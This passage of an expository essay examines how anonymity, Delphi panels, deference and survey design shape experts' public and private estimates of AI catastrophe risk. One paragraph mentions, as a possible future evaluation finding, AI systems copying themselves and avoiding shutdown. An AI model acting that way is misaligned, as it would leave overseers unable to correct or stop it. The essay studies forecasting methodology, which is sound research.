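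Before the Fed released any transcripts, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that members questioned each other freely in meetings, tried out ideas that colleagues often rejected, and changed their minds as evidence emerged. A member might be less willing to try out a bad idea if historians will read the transcript.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared deliberations before and after the change and found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chairman. They argue that members who care about their careers have more to lose from dissenting when the debate is public. But the economy and Greenspan's standing also changed during the 1990s, and either could have reduced disagreement even if the transcripts had no effect.

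Comparing new members with experienced ones deals with part of this problem, because both groups faced the same economy and the same chairman, but the new members had more of a reputation to build. Economists who made this comparison by analysing the words in the transcripts found that after 1993 the new members seemed better prepared and brought more data to the discussion of the economy, but also became more conformist in the policy debate. This is consistent with the experiments on accountability, in which people who expected to justify their views sometimes thought harder and sometimes moved towards their audience's views.

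The transcripts may also exaggerate the decline in disagreement. Some economists argue that the committee moved its real debate to informal, unrecorded conversations before the meeting. Even the earlier transcripts don't show what members would have said in complete privacy, since they were speaking in front of a powerful chairman.

The committee's public statements reveal even less about what its members believe. In a column on the historical transcripts, Gorodnichenko describes lasting differences in members' beliefs about how interest rates affect the economy. These differences rarely show in the statements, which typically sound unanimous. A joint statement on AI risk by a company or a group of scientists could hide similar differences.

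The central bank evidence shows what people were willing to say. It is little help in judging who was right, because nobody can observe how the economy would have developed under an interest rate the committee rejected.

### Applying this to estimates of AI catastrophe

To learn whether an AI researcher shades her estimate in public, we have to find out what her audience rewards. A junior employee whose bosses all say 10% has a reason to say 10% too, roughly like the managers Scharfstein and Stein describe. A commentator competing for podcast invitations is closer to the economist in the forecasting contest and may do better by saying 2% or 90%. Both effects could occur in the same field.

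People who state a P(doom) lack some of the constraints on the other forecasters. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's first model, clients can compare the forecast with the outcome, which limits how far a forecaster can usefully stray from the truth. Listeners can judge a P(doom) only against other people's estimates or their own opinion. Agreement may then matter more, and an extreme number is less risky for its author because nothing will show that it was wrong.

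Keeping estimates private would not necessarily make them accurate, either. The Chicago doctors' private estimates of survival were far too long even though they could learn from earlier patients' deaths, and AI researchers have no earlier extinctions to learn from.

Forecasts with a near deadline are a partial exception, but forecasters can be embarrassed only for overestimating the risk. If someone gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years and nothing happens, people will remind him of it, but nobody would survive extinction to complain about a forecast of 1%. In the picnic model, this makes *w* zero, so a forecaster who cared only about future complaints would report 0% whatever she believed. A forecaster who believes the risk is high can also avoid embarrassment by choosing a distant deadline or none.

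This reverses for a catastrophe that most people survive. Survivors would be much angrier with experts who had played down the danger than with those who had raised a false alarm, so *w* would be large and the safest report would be too high, as it was for summer rain. Many definitions of P(doom) include both kinds of outcome, so the same forecaster could have a reason to understate one part of her estimate and overstate another.

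## What anonymity does in Delphi panels and other expert protocols

Experts on a *Delphi* panel answer separately in writing, without meeting, then see a summary of the group's answers without names and answer again. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method in the late 1940s and the 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. There is fairly good evidence that the method improves estimates, but very little of it concerns anonymity.

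### One question through the rounds

Suppose nine experts estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

| Round | Estimates (%) | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 5 | 3 to 15 |
| Second | 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 60 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| Third | 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 10, 15, 60 | 5 | 3 to 10 |

After the first round, the organizers tell everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which they also invite anyone outside that range to defend or reconsider their answer. Here, those are the experts who answered 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%. The organizers circulate the reasons without names, and everyone answers again. The expert at 30% comes down to 15%, but the expert at 60% stays there.

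In the third round only one answer changes, by one point, so the organizers stop. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, think three rounds are generally enough and warn against adding more to force agreement, because panellists may have good reasons to differ. The panel's forecast is the final median of 5%, the same as in the first round, although the panel now looks more united.

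Most such panels are confidential rather than anonymous. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, says only that the organizers don't attribute opinions to individuals when reporting them to the group. If an expert estimates a 60% risk, her colleagues won't know the estimate is hers, but the organizers normally will, since they have to send her the next questionnaire and ask for her reasons.

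### What each part was for

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three problems with ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, although how much someone talks has little to do with their knowledge. Much of the conversation is what Dalkey calls noise, meaning talk that serves individual or group interests instead of helping to solve the problem. People also feel pressure to conform.

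He matches a feature of Delphi to each problem. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, and controlled feedback reduces noise because the organizers decide what information reaches the panel. Taking a median reduces the pressure to conform, because the panel can give an answer while its members still disagree. Rowe and Wright count iteration as a separate feature, which lets panellists change their minds without losing face.

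So Dalkey dealt with conformity mainly by not requiring experts to agree, and hid their names mainly for another reason. A committee could drop the requirement to agree without hiding names, by taking the median of signed estimates. An anonymous panel that had to reach a consensus would still put pressure on the expert who estimated 60% to agree with the others.

### Whether the gains come from anonymity

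RAND tested the method in 1968, mostly on students, with factual questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answer on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

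In a second experiment, 23 people answered alone, answered again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback made the median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of anonymity. In the first, the discussion groups followed a set procedure and tried to reach a consensus, while the questionnaire groups answered four times and saw each round's median. In the second, everyone received the feedback before the discussion, so some of the easier improvements may have happened before anyone spoke.

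In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with simple averages and with ordinary groups. The table also includes comparisons from their 2001 chapter with the *nominal group technique*, in which people estimate alone, discuss their answers in person and then estimate alone again.

| Alternative to Delphi | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference | What differs |
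|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 | Iteration and feedback |
| Ordinary discussion group | 5 | 1 | 2 | Anonymity and nearly everything else |
| Nominal group technique | 1 | 2 | 3 | Discussion in person |

The 12 wins to two are no evidence about anonymity, because people in both conditions answered privately. The five wins to one might reflect anonymity, but also the feedback, the extra attempts or the use of an average. The count is also small. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least five of six decisive studies about 11% of the time. (The 2001 chapter gives one tie for this comparison instead of two.)

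The comparison between Delphi and the nominal group technique comes closest to isolating the effect of anonymity. Both methods let people give their final estimates in private, but only the nominal group technique lets them see who is making each argument. If hiding the speaker's identity greatly improved accuracy, Delphi should usually be more accurate, but it isn't. However, the discussion in the nominal group technique also lets people explain themselves better, which could offset any harm from knowing who is speaking.

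None of these comparisons tests the effect of anonymity alone, which would require two Delphi panels that differed only in whether names appeared beside the answers. They also measure how accurate the answers were, rather than whether panellists gave their real views.

*Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, reports that few studies have tried to validate Delphi and that these often fail to describe the relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright add that laboratory versions typically use students instead of experts and give them average estimates without the reasons behind them.

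### Pressure from a majority without names

Seeing a median of 5% is enough to make a panellist who answered 60% feel out of line, even if she doesn't know her colleagues' names. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that this kind of feedback may encourage the group pressure that Delphi was supposed to prevent.

Rowe and Wright tested different kinds of feedback in 1996. Some people made their forecasts again without feedback, while others first saw either the group's means and medians or other people's reasons without any averages. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Those who saw averages changed more, but did not tend to become more accurate. Rowe and Wright conclude that people respond more strongly to a majority than to arguments, although the arguments help them more.

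Their results support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. People who answered again without seeing anyone else's forecasts also made larger changes than those who saw reasons. Some of the changes in the group that saw averages may therefore have been ordinary instability rather than conformity.

The classic procedure also gives panellists a practical reason to move closer to the group. If only those outside the middle half have to defend their answers, the expert at 30% can avoid writing a defence by coming down to 15%. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone for reasons, because people with similar forecasts may have different grounds for them. This would also remove the extra work of being in a minority.

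Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, went much further in its criticism. He called Delphi's agreement "specious consensus" and thought the method encouraged conformity and penalized dissent. He quotes a reviewer who found the rounds quite similar to laboratory techniques for studying conformity. Sackman's warning about agreement seems right, since the expert's change from 30% to 15% looks the same in the results whether her colleagues' reasons convinced her or she just didn't want to be an outlier. But he had no experiment showing how often each happens.

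### Does anonymity remove responsibility?

Sackman also objected that anonymity makes people less accountable for both the method and the findings. A panellist can give a snap answer to a vague question, the report will present it as part of an expert consensus, and readers won't be able to tell who was careless.

Dalkey had described much the same thing as an advantage five years earlier. He wrote that anonymity and a group answer let panellists share responsibility, which he found refreshing and thought made them less inhibited. He also claimed, from his own experience and that of other practitioners, that panellists accept Delphi results more readily than a consensus reached in a meeting. Both men could be right, since a researcher who faces no consequences for writing 60% may be more candid but also less careful.

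Raters in an experiment by Chang and colleagues judged forecasters' explanations without seeing names, which suggests a partial answer to Sackman. A Delphi panel that asks everyone for reasons is similar, although perhaps nobody scores the reasons.

Sackman wanted institutions to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles. For informal exercises, he suggested mixing questionnaires with face-to-face debate and varying the type and level of anonymity in a controlled way, which would have begun to test the effect of anonymity.

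### Who knows what in other protocols

Later protocols for expert judgment make different choices about who can see an expert's answer.

| Protocol | What panellists see | What readers normally see | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Answers and reasons without names | The group's result | Prominent people can't dominate |
| Cooke's classical model | Usually no feedback before they answer | The panel's names, but not who gave which answer | Readers can judge the panel, and experts can be candid |
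| SHELF | Each other's answers, in open discussion | An agreed result and the reasoning behind it | Experts can question each other's evidence |
| IDEA | Answers under codes, then a discussion | An average of second, private answers | Experts can share evidence with less pressure from status |

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model for technical risks such as nuclear accidents. Analysts include some questions from the experts' field whose answers they know or will soon learn, and give more weight to experts who do well on them. They publish the experts' names so readers can see who was consulted, but keep the names separate from the answers, which makes it harder for an employer or a lawyer to confront an expert with a particular number. But the weights wouldn't detect an expert who shaded only their extinction estimate, since that expert could answer all the test questions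 honestly.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on open discussion. Experts first write down their own judgments, then compare them and try to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the debate. An expert can accept such a figure without claiming it as her own belief, which helps the group reach a usable answer. But this also makes the final figure a poor guide to what she believes, and her first written judgment would be a better one.

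IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts make private estimates, see the group's estimates with codes in place of names, discuss the differences and estimate privately again. The protocol's designers wanted to keep the benefits of discussion, such as clearing up misunderstandings about the question, without forcing people to agree. The codes protect an expert's anonymity less if she defends her own number in the discussion, particularly in a small group where colleagues recognize her views.

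In all three protocols, the organizers can usually link answers to people, so the answers are confidential rather than anonymous. The protocols mainly protect experts from colleagues or from readers. An AI company employee may worry more about readers and a young academic more about colleagues, so the same protocol could make one more candid and have little effect on the other.

### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

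*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. The organizers, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to misaligned systems. They recruited panellists through direct invitations, recommendations from other panellists, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They could track responses for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey.

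Panellists rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. A panellist might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic, which would mean a 15% chance of catastrophe. Panellists divided the points once assuming that organizations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

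| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are much higher than the ESPAI medians even though they cover only five years, but they aren't estimates of P(doom). Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic. One panellist doubted that any amount of money could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years, citing figures on scams and trade disputes. Someone can give a high probability of such losses without sounding as if they expect human extinction, so panellists may have felt less pressure than if they had been asked for P(doom).

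Saeri and colleagues describe the contributions as anonymous, and panellists saw other people's reasons without names. But in later rounds the survey filled in each panellist's earlier answers, so the system had to link those answers to the respondent, which made the panel confidential rather than fully anonymous. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors, and the acknowledgements name others, although people could choose to remain unnamed. As in Cooke's model, readers can often see who took part but not who gave which estimate.

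The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of the previous round's answers, along with comments and summaries of them, and could revise their own answers. The main article doesn't compare severity estimates between rounds, so it is unclear whether the panel became more worried, less worried or just more united.

In the published comments, one panellist reported raising a rating of governments' responsibility after further reflection. Another accepted that there might be no consensus but stood by the view that every group was highly vulnerable to false information. The second comment fits the idea that anonymity makes dissent easier, but the panellist might have written the same under a real name. The organizers chose the comments partly for being distinctive and clear, so the selection doesn't show how common dissent was.

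Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If the least worried panellists left because the study bored them, concern would appear to rise in later rounds even if nobody changed their mind. A comparison between rounds should therefore include only the people who answered both. The people who left may also have been the least willing to defend an unusual answer, in which case the panel would seem freer to disagree than it was.

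Saeri and colleagues credit the Delphi method with reducing conformity and the influence of status, but their study can't test this because all panellists had the same privacy terms. Even a clear movement towards the average would not show social pressure, since panellists may also have changed their minds after seeing each other's reasons and thinking for a month or so. The first-round answers are the best evidence of what panellists thought independently, because nobody had yet seen the group's results. But panellists may have adjusted those answers for the organizers, who had invited many of them personally and later listed many of them as co-authors.

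## What happens when experts see each other's estimates

Suppose a researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 40%, then finds out, perhaps from Delphi feedback, that most of her colleagues say about 10%. A week later she says 20%. She may have *learned* something, for example if a colleague told her about a safeguard she hadn't considered. She may have *deferred*, giving weight to her colleagues' estimates because she thinks they are competent, without hearing their reasons. Or she may have *conformed*, still believing 40% but saying 20% to avoid their disapproval.

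An expert who lowers her stated estimate from 40% to 20% after seeing other experts' estimates may have learned something from them, deferred to their judgment, or conformed while still believing 40%. Only conforming is social desirability bias, and it is the only case in which an anonymous survey could recover the 40%.

Psychologists usually call learning and deferring informational influence, and conformity normative influence. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard that compared the two. Some participants exchanged answers face to face, and others did so anonymously. People moved towards the group in both conditions, but significantly less when anonymous. So anonymity seems to weaken a group's influence without removing it, perhaps because people still treat others' answers as evidence.

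### Forty experts who count as three

Averaging many estimates works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. It works less well if the experts tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose *n* experts make errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the errors were independent, the average of *m* experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

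m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is:

40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 40 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 3.1

The average of these 40 experts' estimates is only about as reliable as the average of three independent estimates. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the group can never be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ r independent experts, or about 3.3 here. With the same correlation, even the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI would be equivalent to only about 3.3. A large survey can still accurately measure what researchers think, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right.

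The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors are for P(doom), since that would require knowing how wrong each estimate is. Their errors can also correlate even if the experts never have any contact, for example because they read the same papers or work in an industry that attracts optimists.

Seeing other estimates can lower the effective number without making the average less accurate. Suppose 40 experts with independent errors all adopt their group's average. They now agree completely, so *r* and the effective number are both 1, but their shared estimate is as accurate as the average of 40 independent ones. An outsider might still mistake the 40 identical answers for 40 separate confirmations.

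### Students who converged without improving

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006 (198). They answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so nobody could earn more by agreeing.

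When students could see other answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective error barely changed. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this with a score that runs from 0, when all 12 estimates lie on one side of the truth, to 6, when half lie on each side. Seeing other answers lowered the score by about one point. Students' confidence also rose more than it did when they answered alone.

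Students may have conformed even before they saw anyone else's estimates. Their first estimates seemed less varied when they knew the group would receive information about those estimates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy if their estimates were far from everyone else's. This would be striking, because the students were promised anonymity and had no contact with each other. But the difference came mainly from the questions about crime, so it may have another cause.

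The result looks less discouraging for individuals than for groups. If errors are squared, the error of a group's average equals the average error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. The variance fell while the group's error stayed about the same, so the average student must have become more accurate. Becker makes this point and cites Farrell's reanalysis of the data, which confirmed it. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the lack of improvement in the groups surprising, since an earlier study had found that feedback made estimates more accurate.

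### When influence helps and when it hurts

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control group. Everyone in a decentralized network saw the answers of the same number of people, while a few people in each centralized network had far more influence than the rest. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of gumballs in a jar, then revised their answers. The control group revised theirs without seeing anyone else's, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing other people's answers from the effect of trying again.

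The decentralized groups became more accurate on average, even though their members' estimates became more similar. The centralized groups were as likely to get worse as to get better, because the result depended on whether the influential people were right.

An invented example shows how both this result and the Zurich one can occur. Three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 20.

| What happens | Estimates | Average |
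|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen the other answers | 18, 20, 52 | 30 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 24, 25, 41 | 30 |
| Only the least accurate person moves halfway | 18, 20, 41 | 26.3 |
| The other two move halfway to the least accurate person | 35, 36, 52 | 41 |

If everyone moves equally toward the average, it stays at 30, but the range no longer includes the truth, much as happened in Zurich. The average improves if accurate people keep their estimates while inaccurate ones move toward them. It gets worse if the person who estimated 52 is a famous scientist and the other two defer to her.

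Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether centralized or decentralized networks did better depended on the first estimates. Centralized networks did better when a few first estimates were extremely high, because such outliers can distort a simple average and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to be one of them. Decentralized networks did better when the first estimates were more evenly spread. A model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) also implies that the benefit of social influence depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

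This is a problem for AI risk because nobody knows how accurate the first estimates are. If most researchers start too low, discussion may move their estimates closer together around a number that is still too low, and the same applies if they start too high. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes this danger for biased crowds in general, whose members come to see a consensus that may be far from the truth.

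### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

An *independent impression* is what a person would estimate from their own reasoning alone, while an *all-things-considered estimate* also gives weight to what others think. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has given both in public. In a question-and-answer video that the AI evaluation organization METR published in June 2024, he put the existential risk at more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10% to 20% was plausible.

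His explanation sounds more like deference than the conformity that the words "I don't say that" might suggest. He stated the higher figure on camera, and his reason for preferring the lower one had nothing to do with disapproval. If he was sincere, the difference between his two numbers is not an audience effect, and he might well write 15% in an anonymous survey.

He seems to defer a great deal. If his 15% is a weighted average of his own impression, 50%, and other people's average estimate, 5%, then his own impression has a weight of only about 22%. Even if the others all said 0%, its weight would be only 30%. He may not have calculated anything, though, and the people he knows are not a random sample of experts.

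News reports often leave out the higher number. TechSpot's account of Hinton's 2025 CBS interview gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will eventually take control from humans, and its summary of the warning does not mention an adjustment for other people's opinions. A reader could easily take that range as Hinton's own assessment of the evidence.

Averaging such adjusted figures with other people's estimates can count some opinions twice. Suppose four experts each have an independent impression of 10% and a fifth has one of 50%, for an average of 18%. If the fifth expert then gives her own impression a quarter of the weight and her colleagues' average the rest, she reports 20%, while the others still report 10%. The average falls to 12% because her colleagues' opinions now count both through their own answers and through hers, which cuts the weight of her own impression from 20% to 5%.

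Double counting can raise the median estimate without changing the average. If all five experts give a quarter of the weight to their own impression and the rest to the group's average of 18%, four of them report 16% and the fifth reports 26%. The average stays at 18%, but the median rises from 10% to 16%. A survey that reports medians would show more concern even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

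Deference can also be circular. If Hinton lowers his estimate because his colleagues are less worried, and they then lower theirs because he says 10% to 20%, they are partly deferring to their own earlier opinions. ESPAI asks "What probability do you put on" the outcome, without specifying which kind of estimate to give. Some respondents probably report independent impressions and others all-things-considered estimates, so the survey's average may contain an unknown amount of double counting.

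### Months of debate with little agreement

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI. They exchanged estimates and arguments for months, but their views converged very little. Their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

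The students in Zurich converged after seeing only numbers, while the tournament's participants, who also heard each other's reasons, did not. The students were guessing at facts they only vaguely knew, so they had good reason to defer to others. Someone who has spent years on AI risk, or has a strong forecasting record, has more reason to trust their own judgment. The tournament's participants also couldn't find out who was right, so neither side had to admit an error.

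*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, on a related project by the same institute, gives another reason why experts may learn little from each other, even after long discussion. They may disagree about what counts as evidence. The project brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but would change their views if real systems demonstrated the dangers that the theories predict. One of the strongest sources of disagreement that could be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less.

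The lack of convergence is some evidence against strong conformity in the tournament. This evidence is stronger if participants debated under their own names, because they would have faced more social pressure than under screen names. However, conformity within each camp could also have kept the camps apart, since a superforecaster who moved towards the worried experts would have been moving away from other superforecasters.

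Experts' estimates may not be independent even when they continue to disagree. If the sceptics share one set of assumptions and the concerned participants another, the errors within each group may be highly correlated.

### What an hour in a lecture hall changed

The Harvard event in March 2026 produced much more movement in about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions for about 35, and then took audience questions for 13. Kestin also raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human data. The event mainly tested persuasion by a speaker rather than the effect of seeing other people's estimates, but it raises the same problem of distinguishing learning from conformity.

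About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89. Among those 89, the median rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin. The mean rose by only about six points, so the 20-point gap between bins makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
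|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, as one would expect if they were learning new arguments. But they also had the most reason to defer to Soares. If attendees had mainly wanted to please him, those who already knew the arguments might have changed their estimates more than they did, although people with settled opinions may also find it easier to resist pressure. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend. The organizers asked about familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

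Attendees' mean confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people changed their beliefs. It probably is, since someone who only pretends to agree has little reason to feel surer. But the Zurich students also became more confident when their estimates converged, even though their groups didn't become more accurate, so confidence can rise when people defer to others as well as when they learn.

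### Did reading memos shape the Summit survey?

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wrote memos for each other, and some read them before completing a survey on how likely a catastrophe was and which risks should receive more resources. The clearest preference, shared by 43 of the 59 respondents, was for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. In the online discussion of the results, a critic objected that widely read memos by high-status people in the community had promoted this priority, and that the organizers had put those memos on the reading list. He argued that, because the guest list was narrow, presenting the results as agreement among leaders mostly amplified existing voices.

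An organizer conceded that some talks and some of the most popular memos had emphasized the topic, and that some people had answered the survey after reading those memos. But the organizers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some they had first highlighted proved less popular. Many attendees had also thought about these questions long before the meeting. The organizer thought it likely that many had completed the survey before reading the memos, but did not have the full data.

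The dispute was about priorities, so it doesn't directly undermine the survey's 25% median for extinction or disempowerment. Even if the memos changed people's answers, the cause need not be social desirability bias, which would mean giving the fashionable answer without believing it. Readers may instead have been persuaded by a memo's argument or deferred to its author. It isn't possible to tell from the survey which of these happened.

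If the organizers know when each person answered and when the memos appeared, they could compare answers given before the memos with answers given after. But people who answer early may differ in other ways, so it would be better to pick half the attendees at random and send them the memos only after they had completed the survey. Neither comparison would detect influence from before the Summit, and many of the attendees had probably been reading the same authors for years.

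## How the survey form, the interviewer and the sponsor affect answers

Researchers who have never seen a colleague's estimate can still pick up hints about the answer people expect. An interviewer may look surprised, a form may list mostly low percentages, or an invitation may carry the logo of an organization known for worrying about AI. Survey methodologists have measured such effects for decades, mostly with questions about drugs, sex and television. Some of these effects probably have little to do with wanting to make a good impression.

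### Answering a person and answering a screen

People misreport sensitive information quite often, according to *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of survey research by Tourangeau and Yan (2007). Respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of an interviewer or getting into trouble with third parties. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite the review's finding that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

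People tend to admit to more on a self-administered questionnaire than to an interviewer. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists seven comparisons.

| What people reported | Without an interviewer | With an interviewer | Ratio of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking at least 100 cigarettes | Text messages | Telephone | 1.08 |
| A criminal conviction | Mail | Face to face | 1.16 |
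| Marijuana use | Automated voice | Telephone | 1.26 |
| Marijuana use | Computer with audio | Face to face | 1.48 |
| Same-gender sexual experience | Automated voice | Telephone | 1.56 |
| Cocaine use | Computer with audio | Face to face | 1.81 |
| Number of sexual partners | Computer with audio | Face to face | 1.93 |

The ratio of 1.81 means that people made 81% more reports of cocaine use on the computer than to interviewers. Researchers usually assume that the higher figure reflects more honest answers, but this assumption doesn't work for P(doom), because social pressure can push estimates either up or down.

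The number of sexual partners is a better parallel, because men and women may feel pressure in opposite directions. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, surveyed more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, either in person or with one of two kinds of private computer questionnaire. Both private versions tended to reduce the gap between men's and women's reports. If interviewers affect AI researchers similarly, a private form might bring the estimates of worried and sceptical researchers closer together without changing the overall average.

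Stated opinions can also change when people answer privately. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* describes a Pew Research Center comparison in which telephone respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than web respondents to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. But embarrassment may not explain all of the difference. According to *Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990), people who read a list tend to favor plausible options near the top, while people who hear it tend to favor those near the end.

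An interviewer may affect answers less if respondents don't know what she wants to hear. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a paper on surveys of racial attitudes, argues that social desirability bias occurs only when respondents strongly want approval, lack privacy and have a clear idea of which answer is desirable. On this view, an AI researcher who can't tell whether her interviewer is worried or sceptical about AI risk has no reason to adjust her answer in either direction, even if she strongly wants approval.

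### Answers checked against university records

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) compared survey answers with university records to check whether more private answers were also more accurate. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form, and asked about good and bad parts of their academic careers. Graduates who used the web form reported more sensitive information and answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated voice system fell between the two.

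The records also let the team distinguish misreporting from non-response. Without them, a higher rate of bad grades in a web survey might only mean that more people with bad grades answered it. AI risk surveys have no such records, so researchers can't check for this in the same way.

Whether graduates found a question sensitive depended partly on their own record. Yan similarly distinguishes questions that are sensitive to ask, such as those about income, from questions that are sensitive only for people with certain answers, such as those about marijuana use. Asking for someone's P(doom) is probably the second kind. If most researchers feel comfortable giving their estimate, this may only mean that most have an estimate their colleagues would accept.

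Whether a survey uses paper or a screen seems to matter much less than whether an interviewer is present. Yan concludes that the form of self-administration makes no difference, although the graduates were more candid on the web than with the automated voice. A 2000 meta-analysis by Dwight and Feigelson, covering 77 effect sizes from 30 studies, found that people disclosed somewhat more sensitive behavior on computers than by other methods, including paper forms. ESPAI and the two 2021 surveys of safety researchers all used online forms, so the medium is unlikely to explain why their results differ.

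### How a list of answers shows what is normal

In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a list of answers that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others from a list that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Of those given the lower list, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the higher list.

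Schwarz and Hippler explain this by comparing a survey to a conversation. Respondents assume the researchers chose the options for a reason, so they take the middle of the list as typical and the ends as unusual. People who read the answers can make the same inference. In another study, experienced doctors were more likely to consider a symptom serious if a patient reported it as occurring "twice a week" on a list of low frequencies than on a list of high ones.

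A list of answer options might change someone's answer for two reasons. A man who watches three hours of television a day may know this and be embarrassed to tick the highest option, or he may not know how much he watches and use the list to guess. A more private survey could reduce the embarrassment but not the guessing.

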